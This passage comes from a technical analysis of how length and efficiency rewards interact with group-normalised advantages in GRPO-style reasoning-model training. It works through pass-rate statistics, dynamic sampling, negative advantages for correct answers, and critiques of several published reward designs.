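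The gap also looks large next to the average right answer's advantage of only 0.26. Training reinforces the shortest right answer 2.7 times as strongly as the longest, compared with 1.12 times in group A. Still, every right answer has a positive advantage, and training pushes by far the hardest against the wrong one.

If the sixteenth answer were also right, and the sixteen efficiency terms were evenly spaced over the same range, the gap would rise from 0.24 to 3.25. Most of the efficiency pressure on a prompt therefore appears when the last wrong answer disappears from the group, rather than building up gradually as the model improves.

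With a larger efficiency weight, long right answers can get negative advantages even when the group contains wrong ones. If wrong answers earn 0, a right answer falls below the group mean when its reward is less than the pass rate p times the average reward of the right answers. At λ = 0.1, this happens to the longest right answer in the example only if the pass rate is above 97 percent, so fifteen right answers out of sixteen are not enough. Fifteen are enough when λ is above about 0.23.

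Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, reports this reversal in a training run of a 10-billion-parameter model. The length reward began to penalize long correct solutions once a group's pass rate exceeded two thirds. If wrong answers earned nothing, the rule above implies that a long right answer earned only about two thirds as much as the average right answer. A bonus with λ = 0.1 cannot create a gap that wide.

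### When every answer is wrong

A correctness-gated term has no effect in an all-wrong group. Every rollout earns 0, so every advantage is 0.

In an all-wrong group, an ungated bonus behaves as it does in an all-correct group. The rewards are λe, so λ cancels and the advantages are again (e − ē)/sd(e). If the eight answers in group B were all wrong, an ungated bonus would give them the same advantages as before. The 1,600-token wrong answers would get +1.34, more than the +1.06 for the shortest correct answer in group A. The model would learn to give shorter wrong answers, and lowering λ would not reduce this effect.

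This matters most for problems the model can solve only occasionally. Suppose it solves a problem once in fifty attempts, and only by reasoning at length. About 85 percent of groups of eight will then contain no correct answer, and training on these groups favours the shorter attempts. The long, correct solutions may become even rarer before the model has had much chance to learn from them.

Ungated penalties are still in use. *Read Before You Use* (2026) has a language model grade each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, then subtracts a penalty if the answer has more than twice as many words as the reference answer. The penalty reaches 0.5 at four times the reference length and applies to wrong answers too. If every answer in a group scores 0, only the penalty can make their rewards differ. Once they are all within twice the reference length, none is penalized, so the penalty no longer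 favors shorter answers. A penalty that grows linearly from the first token would still favor them.

### Do the advantages diverge?

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) studies what it calls reward collapse, in which a model trained with a length penalty starts writing very short answers and loses much of its accuracy. It argues that when every answer in a group is wrong, a continuous length penalty makes the advantages grow without limit as the answers become similar in length, and that the resulting "explosive gradient spikes" pull the model's answers towards zero length.

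In Proposition 1, they consider two wrong answers with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and rewards −βℓ₁ and −βℓ₂. Each reward differs from the mean by β|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|/2, which is also the standard deviation of the two rewards, so both advantages have size 1. They state this result, but then add that the size goes to infinity as the lengths converge and the standard deviation approaches zero.

These two statements are incompatible. In the proof, the size of the advantage is |Δℓ|/(2σ_ℓ), where Δℓ is the difference in length and σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and σ_ℓ goes to zero while Δℓ stays fixed. But with two answers σ_ℓ is always |Δℓ|/2, so the ratio is always 1. Answers of 500 and 7,000 tokens get +1 and −1, and so do answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, also observe that in groups of two, dividing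 by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. With ε added to the denominator, the advantages shrink to zero as the lengths converge.

Advantages are also bounded in larger groups. In a group of G answers, the advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G, so none can exceed √(G − 1). For the sixteen rollouts that Lee and colleagues used, this limit is 3.87, and GRPO with a correctness-only reward reaches it whenever exactly one answer is right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their formal analysis covers only groups of two, but the bound rules out divergence for every group size.

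The advantage per token saved does diverge as the difference in length shrinks. Between responses of 500 and 7,000 tokens, a gap of 2 in advantage amounts to 0.0003 per token. Between responses of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, it is 2 per token. An ordinary penalty weakens as there is less left to cut, but a normalized one stays just as strong when lengths differ by only a few tokens. This could plausibly make a model's responses shorter than they need to be, though the pressure would be steady, not explosive. The same reasoning applies to all-correct groups, even with a gated term.

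### The collapse experiments

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps under eleven reward designs. In their main comparison, a right answer earned a bonus of 0.3(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L is the cap of 8,192 tokens. They varied β, the weight on the length term for wrong answers, from 0 to 0.10. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer on MATH-500. Before this training, the model scored 88.8 percent and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

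| Weight β on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 87.8% / 2,778 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without it. Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six runs that used a signal only on right answers or a yes/no threshold. They conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is a primary cause of collapse.

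The reward formulas make this conclusion doubtful. In the three runs with β above zero, a wrong answer received a reward of −β(1 − ℓ/L), so a short wrong answer was penalized more than a long one. The proposition assumes a reward of −βℓ, which penalizes long answers more. In an all-wrong group, these runs would have pushed the model towards longer answers, so the proposition's mechanism cannot explain why the model's answers became shorter.

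Two of the published methods they tested have the same problem. ReCut gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 divided by its length, which also favours long failures, and GRPO-LEAD, as they list it, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. Among the collapsing designs whose formulas they list, only the one with the reward c − 0.3ℓ/L favours short failures. Between steps 400 and 1,200, its accuracy fell from 86.8 to 68.0 percent and its response length fell from 3,279 to 561 tokens.

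Every run that collapsed rewarded short correct answers. A run rewarded only for correctness still scored 88.8 percent at step 1,000, with 4,091 tokens. Pressure to shorten correct answers is therefore a more likely cause, and in groups whose answers are all correct, it has full strength whatever the weight. Lee and colleagues identify this pressure as a second cause of collapse and use it to explain the failed run with β = 0. It may also explain most of the other failures.

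This incentive cannot fully explain the pattern, since the first seed with β = 0 had the same incentive and lost only a few points of accuracy. With so few runs, chance could explain much of it. If a run with β = 0 had a one-in-two chance of collapsing, and the small penalties on wrong answers made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three of the other runs collapsed.

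Their training logs are also hard to reconcile with exploding updates. Groups with no variation in reward contribute nothing to the update, and in collapsing runs the share of these groups rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. In stable runs it stayed below 0.35.

They also argue that yes/no length limits are immune to collapse because the reward has no slope with respect to length, but GRPO uses only the rewards of the sampled answers, not that slope. If half the answers in an all-wrong group exceed an ungated limit, those answers get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. A limit is safer because the pressure to shorten answers ends once they are all within it.

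### ACOER, the proposed remedy

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER with three safeguards. Only right answers earn a length bonus. The bonus compares each answer's length with a moving budget, set at 85 percent of the recent average length of right answers and never below 512 tokens. The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 and rises by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by two percentage points or more over 100 steps, the weight falls by 5 percent at a time.

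At step 1,200 the model scored 88.4 percent on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62 percent fewer than before training. On the easiest problems, its accuracy stayed at 97.7 percent while its answers shrank from 2,814 tokens to 603. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

Like λ, the adaptive weight in this method cancels in an all-correct group, so lowering it when accuracy falls weakens the bonus only in mixed groups. The moving budget may have a larger effect. As printed, the bonus formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any answer longer than 1.2 times the budget, and the average correct answer is already about 1.18 times the budget, so an implementation must limit the bonus at some point. If all answers beyond that limit earn the same amount, differences in their length no longer affect the advantages, which could explain some of the stability.

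Lee and colleagues report only one training run for ACOER, which is weak evidence of stability because a fixed bonus with β = 0 also stayed stable in one of its two runs. Shorter training would be even weaker evidence, since every run in the β comparison still scored at least 86 percent at step 200. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also gives a length reward only to right answers. Its 8-billion-parameter model used 30 percent fewer tokens while its average accuracy rose from 69.4 to 71.4 percent, but training lasted only 100 steps.

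## When the efficiency signal arrives during training

A training run produces different kinds of groups as the model improves, so the pressure towards short answers changes. In this section, the pass rate p is the chance that a single rollout for a given prompt is correct. The share of correct rollouts in each group varies around p.

### How often each kind of group occurs

The rollouts for a prompt are independent samples from the same model. The number of right answers in a group therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in G tosses of a biased coin. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, use the same model. A group is all-correct with probability p^G, all-wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, and mixed with probability

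$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| p | All right, G = 8 | Two or more right, G = 8 | All right, G = 16 | Two or more right, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 19% | under 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 74% | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 96% | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 6% | over 99% | 0.3% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 43% | over 99% | 19% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 92% | over 99% | 85% | over 99% |

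A correctness-gated bonus only ranks right answers against each other, so it has no effect unless a group contains at least two. At a success rate of p = 0.1, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer and another 38 percent contain exactly one, so the bonus has no effect in about four groups out of five.

Doubling the group size squares the chance of an all-correct group. With eight rollouts, half of a prompt's groups are all-correct once p reaches about 92 percent. With sixteen, p has to reach about 96 percent. Larger groups therefore delay the strong efficiency signal on easy prompts, but on hard prompts they are more likely to contain at least two correct answers to compare.

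### The average efficiency signal at each pass rate

The average advantage gap for a prompt between a right answer that scores 0.8 on economy and one that scores 0.2 can be found by weighting the gap in each kind of group by these frequencies. This example uses λ = 0.1 and a gated bonus, and assumes that the right answers in every group have the same spread of economy scores as in groups A and B (mean 0.5, variance 0.05). In a group of eight, the gap is 0.11 if four answers are right, 0.17 if seven are, and 2.68 if all eight are. Groups with fewer than two right answers count as zero in the average.

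| p | Average gap, G = 8 | Part from all-correct groups | Average gap, G = 16 | Part from all-correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.08 | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | under 1% | 0.13 | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 8% | 0.12 | under 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 55% | 0.14 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 93% | 0.65 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 2.49 | over 99% | 2.32 | 99% |

With groups of eight, the average gap grows about tenfold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then doubles by p = 0.99. A smaller weight λ makes the rise steeper, because it weakens the signal only in mixed groups. At λ = 0.01, the gap is more than a hundred times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If anything, the table understates the rise, because it leaves out the fact that easy prompts also have more right answers to rank.

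An ungated bonus has the same effect at low success rates. At p = 0.1, 43 percent of groups of eight are all-wrong, and the average gap between short and long wrong answers is about 1.2. The usual problem with such prompts, described by Kim and Barke (2026) in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, is that a weak model produces whole groups without any reward and has to generate many more rollouts before it learns anything. A gated bonus doesn't help, because it is zero in such groups.

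### Why average accuracy does not settle the timing

The efficiency signal arrives late in training only if the training set is hard for the model.

Two training sets on which a model averages 50 percent can give very different efficiency signals. With groups of eight, the average gap is 0.13 if every prompt has p = 0.5. If half the prompts have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.01, the average gap is about 1.25, and nearly all of it comes from the prompts with p = 0.99. If pass rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, one group in nine is all-correct, and those groups supply 77 percent of the efficiency signal.

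Pass rates also vary across prompts in real training sets. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sixteen rollouts per prompt and gave a reward of 1 only to answers that were correct and within 4,000 tokens. At the start, all sixteen rollouts scored 0 on nearly half the prompts. In the middle and later stages, all sixteen scored 1 on close to 40 percent. If every prompt had the same pass rate, that rate would have to be about 94 percent to produce a 40 percent share.

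The share of all-correct groups tends to grow during training. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced dynamic sampling, reports that it kept rising throughout. Kim and colleagues followed individual prompts over three passes through their data and found that 81.2 percent of those fully solved in the second pass were still fully solved in the third. They also had to change training sets for their larger models, because models of 4 billion parameters and up nearly solved many prompts early on in the set that suited a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In those runs, an efficiency bonus would have had many all-correct groups to act on almost from the first step. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, removed such prompts before training began.

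So with a small weight, the model should learn efficiency first on the prompts it finds easy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* includes a relevant comparison. One of its baselines penalizes only correct answers, based on how many standard deviations their length is above the group's average. The table gives accuracy and average tokens after 800 training steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 (hard) | MATH-500 (easier) |
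|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0% / 12,885 | 87.2% / 5,788 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 41.4% / 9,544 | 76.0% / 1,349 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | 41.3% / 10,412 | 60.5% / 1,265 |
| The paper's own method | 44.0% / 8,760 | 88.7% / 2,405 |

The penalty cut answers by more than three quarters on MATH-500 and by a fifth to a quarter on the harder AIME. Making the weight twenty times larger shortened the MATH-500 answers by only another 6 percent. We would expect both results if most of the pressure came from all-correct groups, where the weight cancels. There was still a good deal to cut on AIME, since the paper's own method removed 32 percent of the tokens there and gained accuracy. But there may have been less to cut than on MATH-500, because hard problems need longer answers. These are single runs, and the benchmarks are only a proxy for training prompts of similar difficulty.

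The loss of accuracy on MATH-500 is harder to explain. In principle, the pressure to shorten answers to an easy prompt should ease once some answers become too short to be correct. The group is then mixed again, correctness outweighs length, and the gap between short and long right answers drops from 2.68 to 0.17. The fall in accuracy from 87.2 to 60.5 percent suggests that this limit did not work, at least on problems outside the training set. The larger weight also reduced accuracy far more than the smaller one did, so the weight must have mattered somewhere, presumably in the mixed groups.

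### What dynamic sampling removes

Many training runs never see the strong signal from all-correct groups, because they use dynamic sampling. In *DAPO* the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate G rollouts for each.
2. Check every rollout for correctness.
3. Discard each group in which all rollouts are correct or none is.
4. Put the remaining groups in a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, draw more prompts and repeat.
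5. Compute the advantages for the groups in the buffer and update the model.

*DAPO* justifies step 3 on the grounds that uniform groups contribute nothing to the update and only dilute the batch. Adding dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42 to 50 percent.

An efficiency bonus undermines that reason, because all-correct groups then carry a strong signal. Step 3 discards these groups if it filters by accuracy, but keeps them if it filters by the variance of the total reward. Chang and colleagues list accuracy as the criterion in their settings.

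The steep rise disappears once the filter removes the uniform groups. At p = 0.9 and G = 8, the average gap is 0.16 in the remaining groups, compared with 1.25 over all groups. At p = 0.99, it is 0.17, compared with 2.49. With the filter, the bonus separates correct answers only slightly at every stage of training.

Chang and colleagues consider this an improvement, because the weight no longer cancels and can again adjust the strength of the efficiency signal. The average gaps at p = 0.9 support this view. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the gap over all groups only from 1.25 to 1.33, but after filtering it nearly doubles the gap, from 0.16 to 0.30. The filter also protects correct answers from the large negative advantages they can receive when every other answer in the group is correct too.

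The drawback is a much weaker efficiency signal on the prompts where a shorter answer is least risky. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes giving hard prompts more rollouts, argues that dynamic sampling biases training towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. The model therefore gets little practice at being brief on questions it can already answer reliably. A developer can compensate with a larger λ, but that also increases the efficiency pressure on medium-difficulty prompts, where long reasoning may still be needed.

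Filtering also changes the correctness signal in the groups that remain. Yang and colleagues prove that mixed groups are unrepresentative of easy and hard prompts. A prompt with p = 0.9 passes the filter only if at least one of eight rollouts is wrong, and in the groups that pass, just 82 percent of the answers are right on average. Before any division by the standard deviation, the reward for a right answer exceeds the group mean by an average of 0.18 instead of the true 0.10. Long right answers to easy prompts get this extra reinforcement too.

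The filter also requires more computation, because at p = 0.99 it keeps only about one group in thirteen. Kim and colleagues measured the overhead on a 14-billion-parameter model, using a version of dynamic sampling that generates three times as many prompts as it trains on. Each step used 24,576 rollouts and took 453 seconds, compared with 8,192 rollouts and 248 seconds for GRPO. They also compared how many rollouts the methods needed to reach a common accuracy in eight settings. Dynamic sampling needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many as GRPO in six settings and never reached that accuracy in the other two. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reaches the same performance faster, but it counts training steps rather than rollouts.

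Their own alternative first tests each prompt with a few trial rollouts. It goes further than dynamic sampling because it permanently drops any prompt whose trial rollouts are all correct. This saved 23 percent of rollouts without hurting accuracy when correctness was the only reward. With an efficiency bonus added, it would permanently remove the prompts with the strongest efficiency signal.

Liu and colleagues found that without dynamic sampling, their model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though the limit was 4,000. With it, length dropped quickly and then rose again towards the limit. They conclude that easy prompts had come to dominate the batch and taught the model to be too brief. Their reward makes this explanation doubtful, because when all sixteen rollouts in a group earn 1, their advantages are all zero and the group cannot push the model in any direction. They normalized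 by the standard deviation of the whole batch, but subtracted each group's own mean first, so the advantages are still zero. Something else must have caused the early plateau, perhaps the smaller number of useful groups per step. The experiment is good evidence of how common uniform groups are, but weak evidence of what dynamic sampling does to a graded efficiency bonus.

### The GRPO and DAPO runs in *APR*

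Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a graded penalty under both GRPO and DAPO, using the two penalty weights described earlier. With the smaller weight, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy DAPO reached after 50. With the larger weight, GRPO needed 600 steps to produce answers as short as DAPO's were after 50 steps.

DAPO's lead over GRPO in shortening answers does not necessarily contradict the analysis above, which predicts that GRPO should shorten them faster because it keeps the all-correct groups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling, and Chang and colleagues attribute DAPO's lead to a separate component, the soft overlong punishment. This penalty applies to right and wrong answers alike and grows as an answer approaches the length cap. In *DAPO*, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the penalty starts at 16,384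 tokens and reaches 1 at 20,480.

That attribution is plausible for this model. Before training, 351 of its 480 answers on AIME 2024 and 525 of its 8,000 answers on MATH-500 were unfinished at the 8,192-token cap. A penalty near the cap would have applied to a large share of rollouts on difficult problems from the first step, and it would have been strong in mixed groups.

The two runs also differed in other ways. Only GRPO penalized drift from the starting model. DAPO used a looser upper clipping limit, a ten-step warm-up and a higher weight decay. It also generated rollouts for at least 384 prompts per step to train on 128, while GRPO generated them only for the 128 it trained on. DAPO's 50 steps therefore used at least 153,600 rollouts, compared with 256,000 for GRPO's 250 steps and 614,400 for its 600 steps. Measured in rollouts instead of steps, DAPO's lead shrinks from fivefold to at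 most 1.7-fold for accuracy, and from twelvefold to at most fourfold for length.

The analysis fits better with the results between steps 50 and 100, when answers became 13.6 percent shorter under GRPO, a faster drop than under DAPO. Chang and colleagues take this as proof that their length penalty provides a strong gradient once the early difficulties are over. A growing number of all-correct groups would also shorten answers, but Chang and colleagues do not report how many such groups the run contained. Their penalties are also much larger than a bonus with λ = 0.1, so mixed groups alone could have produced the drop.

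### Is a faint signal learned slowly or never?

Suppose a run contains only mixed groups like group A. The bonus favours short answers in every group, while chance differences in length between right and wrong answers favour short answers in some groups and long answers in others. Over many groups, the chance differences average out and the bonus adds up. The remaining question is how many rollouts this takes.

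A deliberately simple model gives an estimate. Assume that

- training can change only one thing, a general tendency towards answers with higher economy scores;
- every group has four right and four wrong answers, with λ = 0.1 and a gated bonus;
- the economy scores of right and wrong answers have the same distribution, with variance v = 0.05, so that length is unrelated to correctness.

Each rollout pushes on this tendency by its advantage times the distance of its economy score from the average. The bonus contributes 0.5 × (0.1/0.525) × 0.05 ≈ 0.0048 per rollout on average, where 0.5 is the share of right answers and 0.525 is the group's standard deviation. The random part has a standard deviation of about 0.22, because the advantages have a typical size of 1 and the economy scores a standard deviation of √0.05. The noise in an average over N rollouts shrinks with √N. It equals the signal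 when

$$N \approx \frac{\sigma_R^2}{p^2\,\lambda^2\,v} \approx 2{,}200$$

with p = 0.5. If the model can adjust the length of its right answers separately, the wrong ones add no noise and the number falls to about 1,100. In the best case, then, the signal matches the noise after one to two thousand rollouts. A single step in *DAPO* uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 in all, which would put the signal at roughly two to three times the noise.

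The required number of rollouts grows quickly as λ or the spread in length shrinks. It is inversely proportional to λ², so λ = 0.01 requires 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts, or 12 to 25 such batches, and λ = 0.001 requires 10 to 20 million. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trained for 200 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 512, by which point accuracy had stabilized. If the batch size counts prompts, that is 1.6 million rollouts, enough for λ = 0.01 but far too few for λ = 0.001. The lengths of the right answers in group A have a standard deviation of about 1,800 tokens. If it were 400, the required number of rollouts would be twenty times as large.

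So a weight of 0.1 is probably large enough for the model to learn from, slowly, even if every all-correct group is thrown away. That only means the signal is detectable, and several things could still obscure it.

The most serious problem is a real connection between length and correctness. In a study of training with hints, Kim and Barke split the error of a gradient estimate into a systematic part and sampling variance. More rollouts reduce only the variance. The simple model's third assumption, that the correctness reward has no systematic effect on length, is fragile. If right answers are just 80 tokens longer than wrong ones on average, with a cap of 8,000, the correctness reward favours long answers as strongly as the bonus favours short ones. If the difference is 800 tokens, the correctness reward's effect is ten times as strong as the bonus's.

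A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also limit the bonus's effect. The penalty pulls the model back more strongly the further it drifts, so a weak, constant push from the bonus may change response length only slightly, however long training lasts.

Clipping may weaken the efficiency bonus more than one would expect. Nearly every right answer in a mixed group has a positive advantage, so training raises the probability of its tokens until they reach the upper clipping limit. Past that limit, the size of the advantage makes no difference, so a token ends up with the same probability whether the right answer is long or short. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 1 percent of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning and strongly influence how long an answer gets. Liu and colleagues, like DAPO,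 use a higher upper limit, which lets the bonus affect more of these tokens.

A prompt yields mixed groups for only part of a run. If the model learns to solve it within a few dozen steps, the faint efficiency signal from those groups has little time to add up. Once the groups are all correct, plain GRPO provides a strong efficiency signal. Dynamic sampling instead drops the prompt from the training batch, so the length of its answers changes only through what the model learns from other prompts.

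## What happens when the efficiency weight is raised

If the efficiency signal in mixed groups is too weak, a developer can raise the efficiency weight λ. Yan and colleagues describe the choice of weight as a dilemma, in which a mild penalty fails to curb needless tool calls and an aggressive one makes the model avoid tools it needs. With a large weight, the reward for a correct but inefficient answer can fall below the group's average, and training then makes that answer less likely.

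### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

Take a gated penalty, where a right answer earns 1 − λq and a wrong one earns 0. Here q runs from 0 for the cheapest possible answer to 1 for the most wasteful, so q = 1 − s. If the right answers in a group have an average penalty score of q̄, the group's mean reward is p(1 − λq̄). A right answer gets a negative advantage if its own reward is below that mean, which happens when

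$$\lambda\,(q - p\,\bar q) > 1 - p$$

The right-hand side is the share of wrong answers in the group, so a smaller weight is enough as that share shrinks. The table gives the threshold for a long right answer with q = 0.8 in a group whose right answers average 0.5, and the equivalent weight for a gated bonus.

| Pass rate | Penalty weight above which the long right answer turns negative | Same threshold for a bonus |
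|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.11 | never |
| 1/2 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| 7/8 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 15/16 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| All right | any | any |

A weight that is safe for hard prompts may not be safe for easy ones. Suppose seven of eight answers are right, with penalty scores evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8. At λ = 0.1, the longest right answer has an advantage of +0.28 and the shortest +0.47. At λ = 0.5, the longest has −0.21 and the shortest +0.92. The wrong answer's advantage is about −2.6 at λ = 0.1 and −2.5 at λ = 0.5, still far below that of even a heavily penalized right answer.

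Mean-centring alone causes the change of sign. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is positive, changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, so Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, has the same thresholds. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) has them too. It subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, which gives the centred reward multiplied by G/(G − 1).

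Division greatly affects the size of the advantage, though. At λ = 0.1, it changes the advantage of the longest answers in the all-correct group B from −0.03 to −1.34, and only the larger penalty could do much damage in a single step.

### A worked example with six answers

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies these negative advantages as the root cause of the accuracy models lose when developers add length penalties to GRPO. Its main example is a group of six answers, three of them correct. The correct answers take 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and earn rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the length penalty. The wrong ones earn 0. According to the paper, the penalty lowers the advantage of the 4,000-token answer from 1 to −0.17.

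The mean reward is 1.53/6 = 0.255, so the long answer's reward is 0.055 below the mean. Dividing by six when computing the standard deviation gives 0.301 and an advantage of −0.18, while dividing by five gives 0.329 and an advantage of −0.17. The starting advantage of 1 comes from dividing by six, so it should be compared with −0.18. If we divide by five throughout, the advantage falls from 0.91 to −0.17. The choice of divisor doesn't matter here because the advantage becomes negative either way.

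The weight in the example matters more. Li and colleagues computed the rewards with a formula by Arora and Zanette, which they call RLOO-LP when combined with RLOO. The formula takes the number of standard deviations a right answer's length is above or below the average for right answers, maps that number to between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve, multiplies the result by a weight α, and subtracts the product from a reward of 1. The three right answers have penalty scores of about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.80, so α has to be 1 to give rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2.

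Under the condition above, the threshold for this group is 0.91, so the example is barely past it. The largest weight in the paper's RLOO-LP results is 0.4. At α = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer would have an advantage of +0.86, compared with +1.09 for the shortest.

Right answers can get negative advantages at lower weights too, if most of the group is right. In an appendix, Li and colleagues work through ten answers, eight of them right, under six published reward designs. With RLOO-LP at α = 0.4, a right answer of 6,400 tokens gets −0.02, and the two wrong answers get −0.72. HAPO, which compares each answer with the shortest right answer the model has ever given to that question, gives negative advantages to the largest number of right answers. Six of the eight get −0.1, and the one that matches the shortest length gets +2.29.

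A yes/no length limit can also cause the sign change. With a bonus of 0.5 for right answers within 4,000 tokens, the one right answer that exceeds the limit gets −0.25.

### Is a negative advantage a fault?

Li and colleagues want long correct answers to receive a weaker positive signal than short ones, but never a negative signal, because that discourages valid reasoning. However, the sign of an advantage matters less than it seems to.

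If the rollouts come from the current model and the update is a plain policy gradient, adding the same number to every advantage in a group does not change the expected update. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, pushing all of them up equally has no effect on average. Adding 0.2 to each of the six advantages above would make the 4,000-token answer's advantage positive, but the model would learn the same thing on average.

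The effect on training depends on the gaps between advantages. Without the penalty, the long correct answer's advantage is 2 higher than that of the wrong answers. With the penalty, it is only 0.67 higher, and it is 1.76 below that of the shortest answer. Training therefore favors a long correct solution over a wrong one less strongly. This gap shrinks smoothly as the weight rises, with no abrupt change when the long answer's advantage changes sign.

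The sign of an advantage matters somewhat in practical training, which differs from the plain policy gradient. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently once the model has moved away from the one that produced the rollouts. Some loss functions also divide each rollout's contribution by its length, so the effect of adding a constant to every advantage no longer cancels out. Li and colleagues ran RLOO-LP with both features and made four updates per batch of rollouts. Their diagnosis could therefore be partly right, but the example doesn't establish it.

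If two answers to the same question are both correct, and the model could give the short one just as reliably, a developer who penalizes length wants the long one to become less likely. Making it less likely is a fault if the extra length was useful in a way that a 0/1 score cannot detect. For example, the short answer may have been a lucky guess, or the long one may contain a habit of checking that the model needs for harder problems.

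A large weight also changes what the reward asks for, before any normalization. Consider a question that the model always gets right with one tool call and gets right a share *a* of the time without it. With a gated bonus of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of calls, the average reward is 1 + λ/2 with the call and a(1 + λ) without. Skipping the call therefore pays off when

$$a > \frac{1 + \lambda/2}{1 + \lambda}$$

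At λ = 0.1 the threshold is about 95 percent. At λ = 1 it is 75 percent, so the reward favours skipping a call that would have raised accuracy from 80 to 100 percent. Yan and colleagues warn about this suppression of essential tool use. Normalizing the two rewards separately would not remove the problem if the developer kept the same exchange rate between them.

### Can a wrong, cheap rollout tie with a right, costly one?

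Yan and colleagues object that a wrong rollout with no tool calls can earn as much as a right one with many, and they use this tie to illustrate why mild penalties get "washed out". But such a tie requires an efficiency weight of at least 1, which is not a mild penalty.

With their tool score and an ungated bonus, the two rewards are equal when λ = (T + 1)/T, where T is the number of calls in the correct rollout. This weight is 2 if the correct rollout made one call, 1.33 if it made three and 1.1 if it made ten. Ties therefore occur only at weights above 1, so they cannot explain why a small weight fails.

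A penalty with no upper limit can cancel the reward for correctness even when its coefficient is small. If a correct answer adds 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.1, a correct rollout with ten calls scores 0, the same as a wrong rollout with none. This happens only in extreme cases, since a correct rollout with a single call still scores 0.9 more than a wrong one with none.

Ties and reversals occur in published designs with heavy penalties. ShorterBetter, one of the six designs in Li and colleagues' appendix, gives 2 points for a right answer and deducts 0.001 for each token of difference between an answer's length and that of the shortest right answer. In the ten-answer example, the right answer of 6,400 tokens scores −3.2, below the wrong answers, which score −0.1 and 0. Its advantage is −2.53, compared with about −0.3 for the wrong answers.

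Gating does not rule out a tie between right and wrong answers if the penalty can reach 1. Chang and colleagues deduct 0.0005 per redundant token at their larger setting. As the formula stands, a right answer with 2,000 redundant tokens scores zero, the same as a wrong one, and a right answer with more scores below zero. They chose their coefficients so that the typical right answer would start with a positive reward. With about 1,400 redundant tokens on average, they put the upper bound on the coefficient at 0.0006.

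However, an answer with a positive reward can still have a negative advantage. Suppose a right answer has 1,800 redundant tokens and the right answers in its group average 1,400. At a penalty of 0.0002 per redundant token, its reward is 0.64 and the average right answer's is 0.72, so its advantage is negative only if more than 89 percent of the group is right. At 0.0005, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, and its advantage is negative if more than a third of the group is right.

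Yan and colleagues also state that tied rollouts get advantages near zero. This is true only if the tied reward is close to the group mean, and on a hard prompt it can be well above the mean. Suppose λ = 1 with a yes/no length bonus, and a group of sixteen has two right answers over the limit, seven wrong answers within it and seven wrong answers over it. The right answers and the short wrong answers each earn 1, and the long wrong answers earn 0. The nine answers that earn 1 all get an advantage of +0.88, so training reinforces the short wrong answers as strongly as the right ones.

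### Training with a 4,000-token limit

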